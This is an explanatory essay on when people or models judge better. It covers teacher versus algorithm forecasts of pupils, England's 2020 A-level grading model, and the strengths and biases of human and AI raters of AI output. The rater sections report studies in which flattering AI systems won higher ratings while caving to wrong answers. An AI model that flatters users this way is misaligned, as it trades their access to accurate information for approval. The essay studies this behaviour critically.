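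Grouping pupils by their results probably explains part of the pattern, as it does for teachers. The pattern reverses among pupils with less than CCC, for whom the model's forecasts were too high for 77% at grammar schools, 65% at private schools and 56% at non-selective state schools. *Grade expectations* suggests that able state pupils may also progress less predictably between 16 and 18. Whatever the cause, replacing teachers with this model would not have removed the disadvantage.

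### Before and after the first grades

Whether teachers or models predict better can change within weeks. At a vocational sports school in Amsterdam, nine teachers predicted which of 95 new students would drop out during their first year, and 24 did. Researchers compared the teachers' predictions with those of three algorithms they had trained on the previous four intakes. At the start of the year, the algorithms used school records, intake tests and a questionnaire.

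At the start, the teachers' individual rankings scored only 0.16 on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. That was clearly better than one of the three algorithms and no different from the other two. Averaging the teachers' forecasts gave a better ranking than most of them achieved alone. It also seemed to beat the average of the algorithms, but the evidence for that was weak. The teachers' combined ranking placed about six students in the riskiest 6%. All of them dropped out, and the algorithms had not identified them. The teachers said they relied mostly on attendance, conversations and behaviour in class, which the algorithms' data did not yet cover.

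Ten weeks later, the teachers' and the algorithms' forecasts had both improved. The algorithms now had the first grades and absences, and they ranked the students better than the teachers' combined forecast did. The evidence for a difference was again weak, and only six teachers' second forecasts were usable.

The researchers also averaged the teachers' first forecasts with the best algorithm's. They reported that the combined ranking identified a larger share of the dropouts, but that the share of flagged students who dropped out was no larger. When the number of flagged students is fixed, these two shares must rise together, because both depend on how many flagged students drop out. The benefit must therefore have varied with the number flagged, and with only 24 dropouts, a few students could have produced it.

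### Letting a model weigh what teachers notice

Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, studied a much larger group of people, all born in Britain in one week of 1958. At age 11 they wrote essays of about 250 words imagining their lives at 25. Their teachers rated their general knowledge, number work, use of books and oral ability, and described their behaviour. Many of the pupils later gave blood samples, from which Wolfram calculated genetic scores for 33 traits.

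A language model turned each essay into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Wolfram added several hundred measures of vocabulary, readability and mistakes, although these improved the forecasts only slightly. Wolfram then fitted models to each source of information, alone and together, and tested them on people whom the fitting had left out. The table gives the share of the differences between people that each model explained:

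| Information used | Cognitive ability at 11 | Education reached by 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' assessments | 62% | 29% |
| Essays | 57% | 26% |
| Genetic scores | 15% | 19% |
| All three | 70% | 38% |

The teachers rated their pupils, and a fitted model weighted those ratings to predict how far each pupil would go in education. No teacher made that forecast, so the result doesn't show that teachers predict better than a language model. It is still encouraging for teachers, because their ratings contained slightly more useful information than the pupils' essays, including some that the essays lacked. It also shows that a language model can extract a lot of useful information from a page of a child's writing. The exact figures may not hold for children today, who go through a different school system.

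### Models make group errors too

Jeong, Wu and colleagues, in *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, used surveys and school data from more than 20,000 American pupils to forecast who would score in the top half on a ninth-grade mathematics test. Their random forest was right about 75% of white and Asian pupils, and also about 75% of Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils. But it made different mistakes about the two groups:

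| | White and Asian pupils | Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Top-half pupils forecast for the bottom half | 21% | 37% |
| Bottom-half pupils forecast for the top half | 30% | 18% |

A school that used these forecasts to fill an advanced class would turn away more than a third of the strong Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils.

Some difference is likely even under a fair rule, because 57% of the white and Asian pupils scored in the top half, compared with 38% of the others. Jeong and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by removing low-scoring Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils from the data until the two shares matched. The gap in missed top-half pupils narrowed to 15% for white and Asian pupils against 27% for the others. However, removing a group's low scorers makes its remaining members more likely to score in the top half than other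 pupils with the same records. A model without information about race will then underrate them, so this check can itself create a gap.

Comparing pupils who received the same forecast is more informative. The published rates imply that about 78% of the white and Asian pupils forecast for the top half got there, compared with 69% of the Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils. Among those forecast for the bottom half, about 28% of the first group and 22% of the second reached the top half. These figures give no sign that the model underrated Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils as a group. Strong pupils wrongly forecast for the bottom half are still disadvantaged, though, which the overall accuracy of 75% does not show.

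Jeong and colleagues also tried several methods of evening out the errors. Only those that used a pupil's race when making the forecast brought the gaps close to zero, and using race raises a legal problem similar to the one with correcting predicted grades by gender.

### When an accurate forecast doesn't help

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department estimated how likely each pupil in the middle grades was to finish high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the pupil, school and district. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues compared these scores with the outcomes of about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of the pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. When a pupil who graduated on time was compared with one who did not, the first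 had the higher score 80% of the time.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped pupils by comparing those just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label. These pupils were almost identical apart from the label, so a difference in their graduation rates should be due to it. The label seemed to raise the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so it may have had no effect. Schools may not have known what to do with the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave them no set instructions for acting on a score and did not systematically record how schools responded.

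A successful warning would also make the forecast look less accurate. If a school helps a high-risk pupil and the pupil graduates, the prediction counts as wrong. An official who judged the system only by its accuracy would then hold that graduation against it.

The order of the scores could also mislead schools. A lower score meant a higher risk. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, the system gave white pupils scores of around 0.35 and non-white pupils scores of around 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached white pupils before non-white pupils who needed help just as much.

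Perdomo and colleagues then tested whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the information and another only on facts about schools and districts, and flagged the 11% of pupils with the lowest scores from each. Of the pupils flagged with the first model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those flagged with the second. If extra help adds five percentage points to any struggling pupil's chance of graduating, helping either group would produce the same number of additional graduates. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predicting at the level of schools or districts was also "much more actionable". A state could use such predictions to direct money or training to whole schools.

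The argument depends on help adding the same five points for every pupil. If help instead works for a fixed share of the pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate on time, individual scores are more useful. Without help, 39% of the pupils flagged by individual scores would fail to graduate on time, compared with 32% of those flagged by school and district, so the same effort would produce about a fifth more additional graduates. Targeting whole schools also tends to overlook struggling pupils at good schools.

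### Where each side has the advantage

The lens model equation shows how high C must be for a teacher to match a model of the results. In the earlier example, the model reached .70 and the teacher only .55. To match the model, the teacher would need a C of about .46 instead of .1, which would take a great deal of useful knowledge that the cues lack. If the cues were much weaker, with an Re of .3 instead of .7, a C of about .15 would be enough.

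Teachers therefore have the best chance of beating a model early on, when the records contain little and teachers have seen things that nobody has written down, as in the first weeks in Amsterdam. They can also predict better after rare events like Meehl's broken leg, which a formula is unlikely to include. Models do better when the records contain most of what matters and there are many past cases with known results. New cases also have to resemble the old ones. For example, a model fitted to the A-levels of 2008 could never forecast an A*, because no pupil in its data had one.

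If a teacher has useful knowledge and good records also exist, the teacher can record what they have noticed, and a model can weight it alongside the records. Wolfram's results suggest that this can work well, but fitting such a model requires known outcomes. For AI output without a criterion, developers can fit a model only to the raters' own judgments, which limits its accuracy to G × Re. More labels can bring the model closer to that limit, but to raise it, developers would have to improve the raters' rule or give them better cues.

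## What happened when England graded pupils with a model in 2020?

In 2020 England used both teachers' judgments and a statistical model to decide A-level grades. The government closed schools because of the pandemic and, on 18 March, cancelled that summer's exams. Ofqual then asked every school to give the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, and to rank the pupils in order. The grade was called a centre assessment grade because exam boards call schools and colleges "centres". A model calculated how many of each grade a school should get, and the exam boards handed the grades out in the teachers' order. Ofqual withdrew the results four days after pupils received them.

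Ofqual split the work this way because teachers rank pupils better than they predict grades, as Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains. The centre assessment grades were again optimistic:

| A-level grade | Exam results, 2019 | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Model's grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
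| A or better | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| B or better | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| C or better | 75.5% | 87.0% | 78.0% |

Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally graded pupils as they would perform on a good day. That may be reasonable for any one pupil, but some pupils have a bad day in a real exam. Schools also differed in how generous they were. At one school, 52% of physics pupils had got an A or better over the previous three years, but in 2020 the teachers gave every physics pupil an A or better. Ofqual's main argument for adjusting the grades was that pupils at more cautious schools would otherwise lose out.

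### How the model set the grades

For all but small groups, the model ignored the teachers' grades and used only their rank order. The calculation for one subject at one school went like this:

1. Take the school's results in the subject from 2017 to 2019, and find the share of pupils, *c*, who got each grade or better.
2. Sort A-level pupils across the country into ten bands by their average GCSE grade, and find how often pupils in each band got each A-level grade in the subject.
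3. Use those national rates to predict results for the school's earlier pupils (*p*) and for its current pupils (*q*).
4. Adjust the school's past results by the difference: predicted share = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*). Here *r* is the share of pupils with usable GCSE records, in the past or current group, whichever is lower.
5. Give out the grades in the teachers' order, matching the predicted shares as closely as possible.
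6. Place every pupil on an artificial scale with 100 marks per grade, and move the grade boundaries nationally until the overall results match a national prediction.

In Ofqual's example, 6.7% of a school's earlier pupils had got an A*. The national rates predicted 5.2% for those pupils and 6.5% for the current ones, and *r* was 0.89. The predicted share of A*s was therefore 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9%. In a class of 35, that is 2.8 A*s, so the top three pupils each got one.

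A pupil's own GCSE grades affected only the school's predicted share of each grade. If a pupil with excellent GCSEs raised the predicted share of As, the extra A went to whoever was next in the teachers' ranking.

### Why the best pupil in a class could not get an A*

Suppose that a school has entered 60 pupils for a subject in three years and none of them got an A*. This year it has a class of 20 with similar GCSE grades, so *q* equals *p* and the past results carry over unchanged:

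| Grade | Past pupils with this grade or better | Who gets the grade this year |
|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | Nobody |
| A | 20% | 1st to 4th |
| B | 50% | 5th to 10th |
| C | 80% | 11th to 16th |
| D | 95% | 17th to 19th |
| E | 100% | 20th |

The method rounds to the nearest whole pupil, so in a class of 20, the top pupil gets an A* only if the predicted share of A*s is at least 2.5%, or half a pupil. This is true even if the teachers are certain that the pupil deserves one.

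Outstanding GCSE grades would not be enough either. In Ofqual's illustrative national figures, 36.1% of pupils in the top GCSE band got an A*. One such pupil in a class of 20 adds at most 36.1 / 20 = 1.8 percentage points to the predicted share, which is still below 2.5%. Two such pupils could raise it to 3.6%, enough for one A* between them. Otherwise, the top pupil could get an A* only if the national adjustment in the last step lowered the A* boundary from 600 marks on the artificial scale. That pupil would have 588 marks, or up to about 597 with outstanding GCSEs.

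The underlying mistake is to treat a short record without A*s as proof that no pupil at the school can get one. If every pupil at the school had a 3% chance of an A*, there would be a 16% chance that none of 60 pupils got one. A class of 20 at the same school would still have a 46% chance of including at least one.

Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, published that December, describes a real class of 20 whose best pupil lost an A*. The teachers had given one A*, six Bs, ten Cs, two Ds and an E. The model gave one A, six Bs, nine Cs and four Ds. Since the pupils' rank order stayed the same, only three grades changed: the top pupil's fell from A* to A, the 17th pupil's fell from C to D, and the last pupil's rose from E to D. The teachers' grades were higher than the model's by a total of only one grade, so general optimism can't justify lowering the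 top pupil's grade. Ofqual accepted that this pupil may have been at a disadvantage.

A developer could make a similar mistake by asking people to rank a new AI system's answers and then giving those answers the same distribution of scores that an older system earned. The new system's best answers would then score no higher than the older system's best, even if they were far better.

### Small classes and private schools

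Past results are a poor guide when a school enters only a few pupils for a subject, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades there. It measured the size of a group with the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry over the previous three years:

*N* = 1 / (0.5 / current entry + 0.5 / past entry)

If *N* was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model alone set the school's grades. In between, the exam boards mixed the teachers' and the model's grade distributions, giving the teachers' less weight as *N* rose. At a school whose class sizes stay the same, *N* is 1.5 times the class size, so classes of up to three pupils kept their teachers' grades, and those grades had no weight in classes of ten or more. For a class of eight, *N* is 12 and the teachers' grades got a weight of (15 − 12) / (15 − 5) = 30%.

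Ofqual expected this rule to raise results, because teachers' grades were generous. It could have compensated by lowering grades in larger classes, but decided that those pupils should not pay for other schools' optimism. As a result, grades rose much more in subjects with small classes:

| Subject | Schools where the model alone set the grades | Share of grades at A or better, compared with the national prediction |
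|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 71% | +0.5 points |
| Mathematics | 71% | +0.4 points |
| French | 9% | +10.1 points |
| Music | 3% | +17.5 points |

Private schools enter far more small groups for subjects such as music and languages, according to FFT's analysis in Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (2020). The share of grades at A or better rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, from 43.9% to 48.6%. It rose by 2.0 points at comprehensives, from 19.8% to 21.8%, and by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which often teach large groups. Relative to their earlier results, comprehensives gained almost as much as private schools (about 10% and 11%), while the colleges gained less than 2%.

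Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs in September that the regulator had known about the advantage but was "unable to find a solution to this problem", Tes reported. Taylor still defended the model, saying it reduced private schools' relative advantage overall. That is plausible, because teachers' own grades had also risen slightly more at private schools than elsewhere.

### How accurate the model was

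Ofqual tested 11 versions of the model by using earlier data to predict the 2019 results. In all four A-level subjects in the main comparison, a more complex version that put less weight on small schools' past results predicted the correct grade 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points more often than the version Ofqual chose. Ofqual preferred the simpler version partly because its errors depended less on the mix of pupils at a school.

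The chosen version's accuracy varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Exactly right | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| History | 68% | 99% |
| Biology | 65% | 98% |
| Mathematics | 61% | 96% |
| French | 50% | 92% |
| Music | 47% | 92% |
| German | 42% | 87% |
| Italian | 27% | 75% |

Ofqual emphasised that in 51 of 55 subjects, more than 90% of grades were within one grade of the true grade. That count excludes schools with fewer than ten pupils in the subject, and including them lowers it to 41. Excluding them is partly fair, since the model did not fully determine grades in small classes.

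A more serious problem is that Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it tested the model with pupils ranked by their actual exam marks. The figures therefore show how often the model would be right if teachers ranked every pupil perfectly.

Even if the model predicted the number of each grade exactly, slightly under half of the pupils would get the right grade, by a rough calculation. This assumes that attainment follows a bell curve, that the grades have the same shares as in 2019, and that the teachers' order correlates at .85 with the true order, which is about as good as A-level teachers manage. That is no better than teachers usually do when they predict individual grades themselves, though the model's errors would go in both directions, while teachers' errors are mostly too high.

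Ofqual also found that the model's accuracy was similar to that of ordinary marking, measured by how often an examiner awards the same grade as a senior examiner would. But the examiner has read the pupil's work, and a pupil who suspects a mistake can ask for someone to read it again.

### Fair to groups, unfair to individuals

Pupils received their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades, or about 281,000, from what teachers submitted, and raised 2.2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, and 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more.

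Ofqual checked whether the results had hurt particular groups, such as poorer pupils or ethnic minorities. It found that the changes in their results from 2019 to 2020 were similar to those from 2018 to 2019, and concluded that there was no evidence of bias. This is good evidence that the model did not widen the gaps between groups. But a model that carries past results forward also carries forward any unfairness in them, and a comparison with earlier years can't detect that.

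Group averages can also hide errors that cancel out, such as those at improving and declining schools. In Ofqual's tests on GCSE English language, schools' real results changed more from year to year than the model's predictions did. Pupils at a rapidly improving school would therefore tend to get grades that were too low, and pupils at a declining one would tend to get grades that were too high.

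Ofqual knew that unusual pupils were at risk. According to Tes, minutes of an emergency board meeting the week before results day show that it expected some "unreliable" grades. Its staff had tried to identify the pupils at risk in advance by looking for those near the top of their class who had lost a grade and stood out for either their GCSE results or the grade their teachers gave them. Searching by GCSE results flagged 2,485 entries and searching by teachers' grades flagged 2,272, but only 701 were on both lists.

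No search of the data could have settled these cases. For example, a pupil with excellent GCSEs might be top of the class, and the teachers might submit an A* although the school has never had one. The pupil may be exceptional or the teachers may be too hopeful, and the data would look the same either way. Ofqual therefore left such cases to appeals, where schools could provide more evidence.

The appeals process was a weak safeguard. It was mainly for schools, which could challenge errors in the grades or the data behind them. Pupils could sit an exam in the autumn instead, but university offers depended on the August results. Ofqual withdrew the model before using the appeals process, so nobody found out how well appeals would have worked.

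Outside experts also had little time to look for problems. Ofqual had announced the principles in the spring, and some specialists liked them, including Sherwood (2020), whose *Two and a half cheers for Ofqual's 'standardisation model'* supported the plan as long as schools complied with it. But Ofqual published the full method and the accuracy tests only in the week of the results. FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020* (2020) shows how hard it was to check the method that quickly. Its analysts first thought that one step worked against larger schools, then posted a correction on 17 August, the day Ofqual abandoned the model.

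### Why people accept a bad exam result

Real exams also disappoint many pupils. Ofqual reproduces figures from a 2005 study by Dhillon that compared teachers' estimates with 60,824 A-level results in five subjects:

| | Exams, in Dhillon's study | Model, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the teacher's grade | 36% | 39% |
| Same | 49% | 59% |
| Higher | 15% | 2% |
| Two or more grades away | 9% | 4% |

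By this measure, the model departed from teachers' grades less often than exams do, and large differences were rarer. Exams gave far more pupils a higher grade than their teachers had. But Ofqual thought the main reason for the anger was that pupils had not had a chance to show what they could do. Pupils who do badly in an exam have at least written the answers, whereas in 2020 a pupil could lose a university place because of how other people had performed at the same school years earlier.

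A more accurate model would have assigned fewer wrong grades, but this objection would have remained because pupils would still have had no way to earn a better grade. Ofqual aimed to produce credible national results and treat schools alike, and it largely did so, but accurate national totals could not give pupils what they wanted, which was a grade based on their own work.

### After the model

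On 17 August, Ofqual announced that pupils would get the teachers' grade or the model's grade, whichever was higher. It used the same rule for GCSEs later that month. Since nobody could get less than the teachers' grade, the share of A-level grades at A or better rose from 25.2% in 2019 to at least 37.7% in 2020.

*An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) found that teachers' grades averaged about half a grade higher than results in earlier years, at both GCSE and A level. Most differences between groups had barely changed. At A level, girls did slightly better relative to boys than before, and small classes got slightly more generous grades than large ones. Together, pupils' backgrounds and school type explained less than 1% of the variation in A-level grades.

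These findings are reassuring about bias against groups, but like Ofqual's own checks, they can't show which of the teachers' grades were right, because no pupil sat the cancelled exams. Ofqual's later review also found no evidence that the final system had systematically disadvantaged poorer pupils. It did identify 6,300 GCSE entries, mostly from private schools, whose grades may have been far too high (Whittaker, 2020, *Exams 2020*).

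The reversal helped pupils like the top one in the class of 20, but it also rewarded schools that had been generous. Pupils at the school that gave every physics student an A or better kept those grades, and pupils whose teachers had followed the instructions carefully had to compete with them for university places. This unfairness attracted less anger, probably because pupils can see when their own grade falls from A* to A but may never find out that they missed a place because another school was generous. The inflation later faded, and in 2026 the share of grades at A or better across England, Wales and Northern Ireland was 28.5%.

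How much individual errors matter in AI oversight depends on what the judgment is used for. A developer comparing two versions of a system needs accurate averages and can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors cancel out. But if a monitoring system suspends accounts for suspected misuse, an accurate overall suspension rate does little to help a user suspended by mistake. That user needs a judgment based on their own conduct, and an appeal to someone who can look at it.

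## When do people judge AI output better than AI raters?

Whether a person or an AI rater would judge a suspended user's appeal better depends partly on the question. Whether the user sent 400 copies of the same message is a matter of fact, so the better judge is the one who is right more often. But if the question is whether the message was insulting, the answer depends on how people take it. People's judgment is then the criterion, and an AI rater can at best predict it well.

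### Questions of fact and questions of value

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. The most objective tasks concern surface facts, such as how often a name appears in a document. Guidelines can define the tasks in the middle, such as saying what an unclear photograph shows, but still leave room for doubt. The most subjective tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is sexist, require raters to draw on their own experiences and beliefs. Disagreement about a name count is noise, because one of the raters has miscounted, but disagreement about whether a sentence is sexist may be information the developer needs.

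Forcing raters to agree on a value question can make the labels useless. Kraus and Kroll recount how UCLA researchers defined television violence so strictly that their raters agreed closely. The labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

On a value question, the developer also has to decide whose judgment counts. Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to one group and 20 to another, and 10% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group find an answer harmful. Only 22 raters (8 + 14) object, so a majority vote would label the answer harmless, and that label wouldn't show that most of the smaller group objected. Storing every label with the rater's group keeps that information. If the product is mainly for the smaller group, the developer may reasonably give that group's labels more weight,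 but no measure of accuracy can settle whether to do so.

Some of the disagreement will still be noise. A developer can estimate how much by showing raters the same answers again a few weeks later. Raters who reverse their verdicts were probably guessing or careless, while those who repeat them probably hold different views.

Asking which of two answers is better often mixes facts and values, because an answer can be more accurate but less pleasant to read. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 2,205 pairs of AI answers in seven languages, giving separate verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In about one pair in ten, the annotator preferred different answers on different criteria. A single overall verdict hides such conflicts, so it is safer to ask about truth separately.

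### The weaknesses of human raters

People often disagree about AI output. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, measured agreement on 20 datasets with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. They then replaced one of every three human labels with an AI rater's label and measured agreement again:

| What the raters judged | People only | With the best AI rater as one of three |
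|---|---|---|
| Objects in small photographs | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Right and wrong in real-life anecdotes | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Which of two AI answers is better | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Which of two AI images is better | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Agreement rises when the AI rater is closer than a typical person to the people's shared view. This happened in most rows, but for persuasiveness even the best of 11 AI raters lowered agreement sharply. The low figures for preferences mean that one person's preference is a poor guide to another's. The human raters weren't necessarily careless, because people's tastes in pictures differ.

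Groups of raters can also use the same labels in different ways. Mikhailov and colleagues let annotators declare ties, and on naturalness the annotators did so for 95.1% of pairs in French but only 2.5% in Hindi. The AI systems were given translations of the same 20 prompts, so it is hard to believe that French answers are almost always equally natural and Hindi answers almost never. Fifteen annotators in total covered the seven languages, so the habits of two or three people may explain much of the gap. An AI rater that declared ties as often as the French team would disagree with the Hindi team on nearly all pairs.

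Kraus and Kroll recommend splitting long and complex tasks into small pieces because such tasks raise the risk of mistakes from fatigue, but they don't measure how quickly accuracy falls. Careful rating takes a long time even for ordinary answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, raters spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, including writing a reason for each of the five verdicts, which comes to $5 a pair at the average pay of $25 an hour.

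People also tend to like answers that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a flattering model's answers about 9% higher in quality than a less flattering model's. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose one to continue with. The flattering system was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people also depend too much on models that sound surer than they should.

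Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared ratings like these with accuracy. They created four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by giving it different instructions, then challenged each version repeatedly on factual questions. The version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering version. Separately, 200 people each discussed three political topics with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they gave the accurate version 3.66 for respect and the most flattering one 4.47, and they were less satisfied with the accurate version than with any other.

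Naveed and Fain's result shows that satisfaction ratings can favour a system that gives in when a user is wrong. It doesn't show that people prefer false answers, because participants discussed questions with no correct answer, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The accurate version may also have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and agreement separately. The result also complicates the idea that people's judgment is the standard for value questions. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the quality people most often said they wanted from AI. People may therefore want something different on reflection from what they reward in the moment, and the developer has to choose which to measure.

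Raters who are not part of the conversation may be harder to flatter. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), human annotators chose the more sycophantic of two answers about 50% of the time, showing no clear preference, while AI raters chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The human result probably differs from those of the other studies partly because annotators usually read answers to somebody else's question. If so, developers worried about flattery should rely less on a thumbs-up from the user who received the answer and more on ratings from outside readers.

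### The weaknesses of AI raters

Mikhailov and colleagues compared 12 AI raters, all from 2025 or earlier, with their human annotators. They also swapped the order of the two answers to see whether the verdict changed:

| AI rater | Same verdict as the annotator | Same verdict after the swap | Chose the first position both times | Chose the second position both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 87% | 2% | 1% |
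| GPT-5 | 66% | 83% | 1% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 87% | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60% | 68% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 67% | 22% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 31% | 46% | 4% |

Position bias was severe in the small models and much weaker in the best ones, but even Claude Sonnet 4 changed about one in eight verdicts when the order of the two outputs was reversed. Asking for a verdict in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as a tie removes most of the bias but costs twice as much.

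Only Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators more often than a rule of always giving their most common label, which would have matched 66% of the verdicts. That rule does well mainly because the annotators called 95% of the safety comparisons a tie, and a rater that always gives "tie" is useless. The AI raters, by contrast, picked winners far too often.

AI raters also favour length somewhat more than people do. On average, they chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, compared with 60.2% for the annotators. When they judged overall quality, the gap disappeared for answers of similar length and grew to 9 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Longer answers often contain more information, so these figures don't separate a preference for padding from a preference for content. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang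 (2026) added the same meaningless text to answers and found that it swayed the small model Qwen3-1.7B more than the much stronger MiniMax models (0.55 versus about 0.13 on the paper's measure).

The evidence that AI raters favour their own answers is inconsistent. Mikhailov and colleagues found a preference of 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of the 12 cases where a model rated answers from its own family. GPT-4o mini, for example, favoured its own answers by 10 points but marked down those of GPT-4, an older model from the same company, by 7.

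An AI rater can appear to prefer its own answers when it is only guessing. If it has to choose between its own wrong answer and another model's right one, and can't tell which is right, it will pick its own about half the time, and a careless test will count those picks as favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments with a baseline that allows for this uncertainty. The uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance. Mikhailov and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by comparing each model with other AI raters as well as with people. Some self-preference probably exists, but it is smaller than early studies suggested.

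Small changes to the instructions can change an AI rater's scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had models score answers from 1 to 5, then changed details of the prompt unrelated to the answer. Listing the score descriptions from 5 down to 1, instead of from 1 up to 5, changed between 20% and 24% of GPT-4o's scores, usually by one point. Replacing the numbers with the letters A to E changed 18% to 20%. Adding a reference answer worth 5 points changed 46%, although some of those changes may have been improvements, since the rater then had something to compare with. Li and colleagues did not test these changes on people, who may also be sensitive to some of them.

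Superficial cues can still sway newer raters. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) showed models pairs of answers with the same content, one of which had source labels and citation markers, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 86% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. But when one answer was plainly wrong, all three models picked the correct one at least 93% of the time, regardless of which had the citations. Like authors' names, the citations mattered mostly when the answers differed little in other ways.

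Telling the models to ignore citations removed the bias, but strict instructions also led them to declare ties between answers of different quality. The pairs came from a set in which two human annotators had both seen a real difference in 91 out of 100 cases. Zhao and colleagues got better results by using one call to the model to rewrite both answers without the citation styling and another to compare the rewritten versions. The better answer then won in 96.5% to 100% of cases.

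An AI rater's explanation is not much of a safeguard either, because it can be coherent and still support the wrong answer. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people AI raters' explanations without the answers and asked which answer each one supported. When the AI rater's verdict was wrong, people said the explanation supported that verdict 87% of the time.

### When the rater changes

Companies regularly withdraw old models and release new ones, so an AI rater may change while a developer is using it. If the scores then rise, the developer can't tell whether the system has improved or the new rater is more generous. Yang and colleagues tested what happens with larger versions of the same model, Qwen3, on four sets of examples that people had already labelled:

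| Examples | Qwen3-1.7B correct | Qwen3-32B correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, pairs that set out to fool raters | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, ordinary users' preferences | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM, comparisons on a wide range of tasks | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict, technical questions | 59.5% | 53.0% |

A model almost 20 times as large was much better at recognizing tricks but no better at technical questions. The drops in the last two rows are small enough that they could be due to chance. Four successive releases from the company MiniMax showed no reliable improvement from one to the next. No model was best on all four sets, so a developer can't assume that the newest or largest rater will do better on a particular task.

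When the rater changes, developers should have the new one score some old outputs again. Suppose the old rater gave version 1 of a system an average of 3.8 and the new rater gives version 2 an average of 4.1. Version 2 looks better by 0.3, but if the new rater gives version 1's answers 4.2, version 2 is slightly worse by its scores. Developers should also rescore old outputs when the rater's prompt changes. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three versions of their instructions in 35 combinations of language and criterion, and the same AI rater ranked first with all three versions in only four of them.

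A company can replace a model overnight for everyone who uses it. Teams of human raters also change as people leave, learn and lose interest, but rarely all at once, and their members can train their replacements.

### The alternative annotator test

Developers often justify an AI rater by reporting that it agrees with people, say, 70% of the time. That figure means little without knowing how often people agree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that makes this comparison and ends in a yes or a no. It needs at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 examples that they have all labelled:

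1. Leave out one human rater.
2. For each example, count how many of the remaining raters gave the same label as the AI rater, and how many gave the same label as the person left out.
3. Give the AI rater a point if it matches at least as many as the person does, and give the person a point if the reverse holds. If they tie, both get a point.
4. Work out the share of examples on which each scored a point, and subtract an allowance from the person's share because human labels cost more.
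5. Test whether the AI rater's share is significantly higher than what remains.
6. Repeat with each of the other raters left out, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests.
7. Accept the AI rater as a replacement if it beats at least half of the people.

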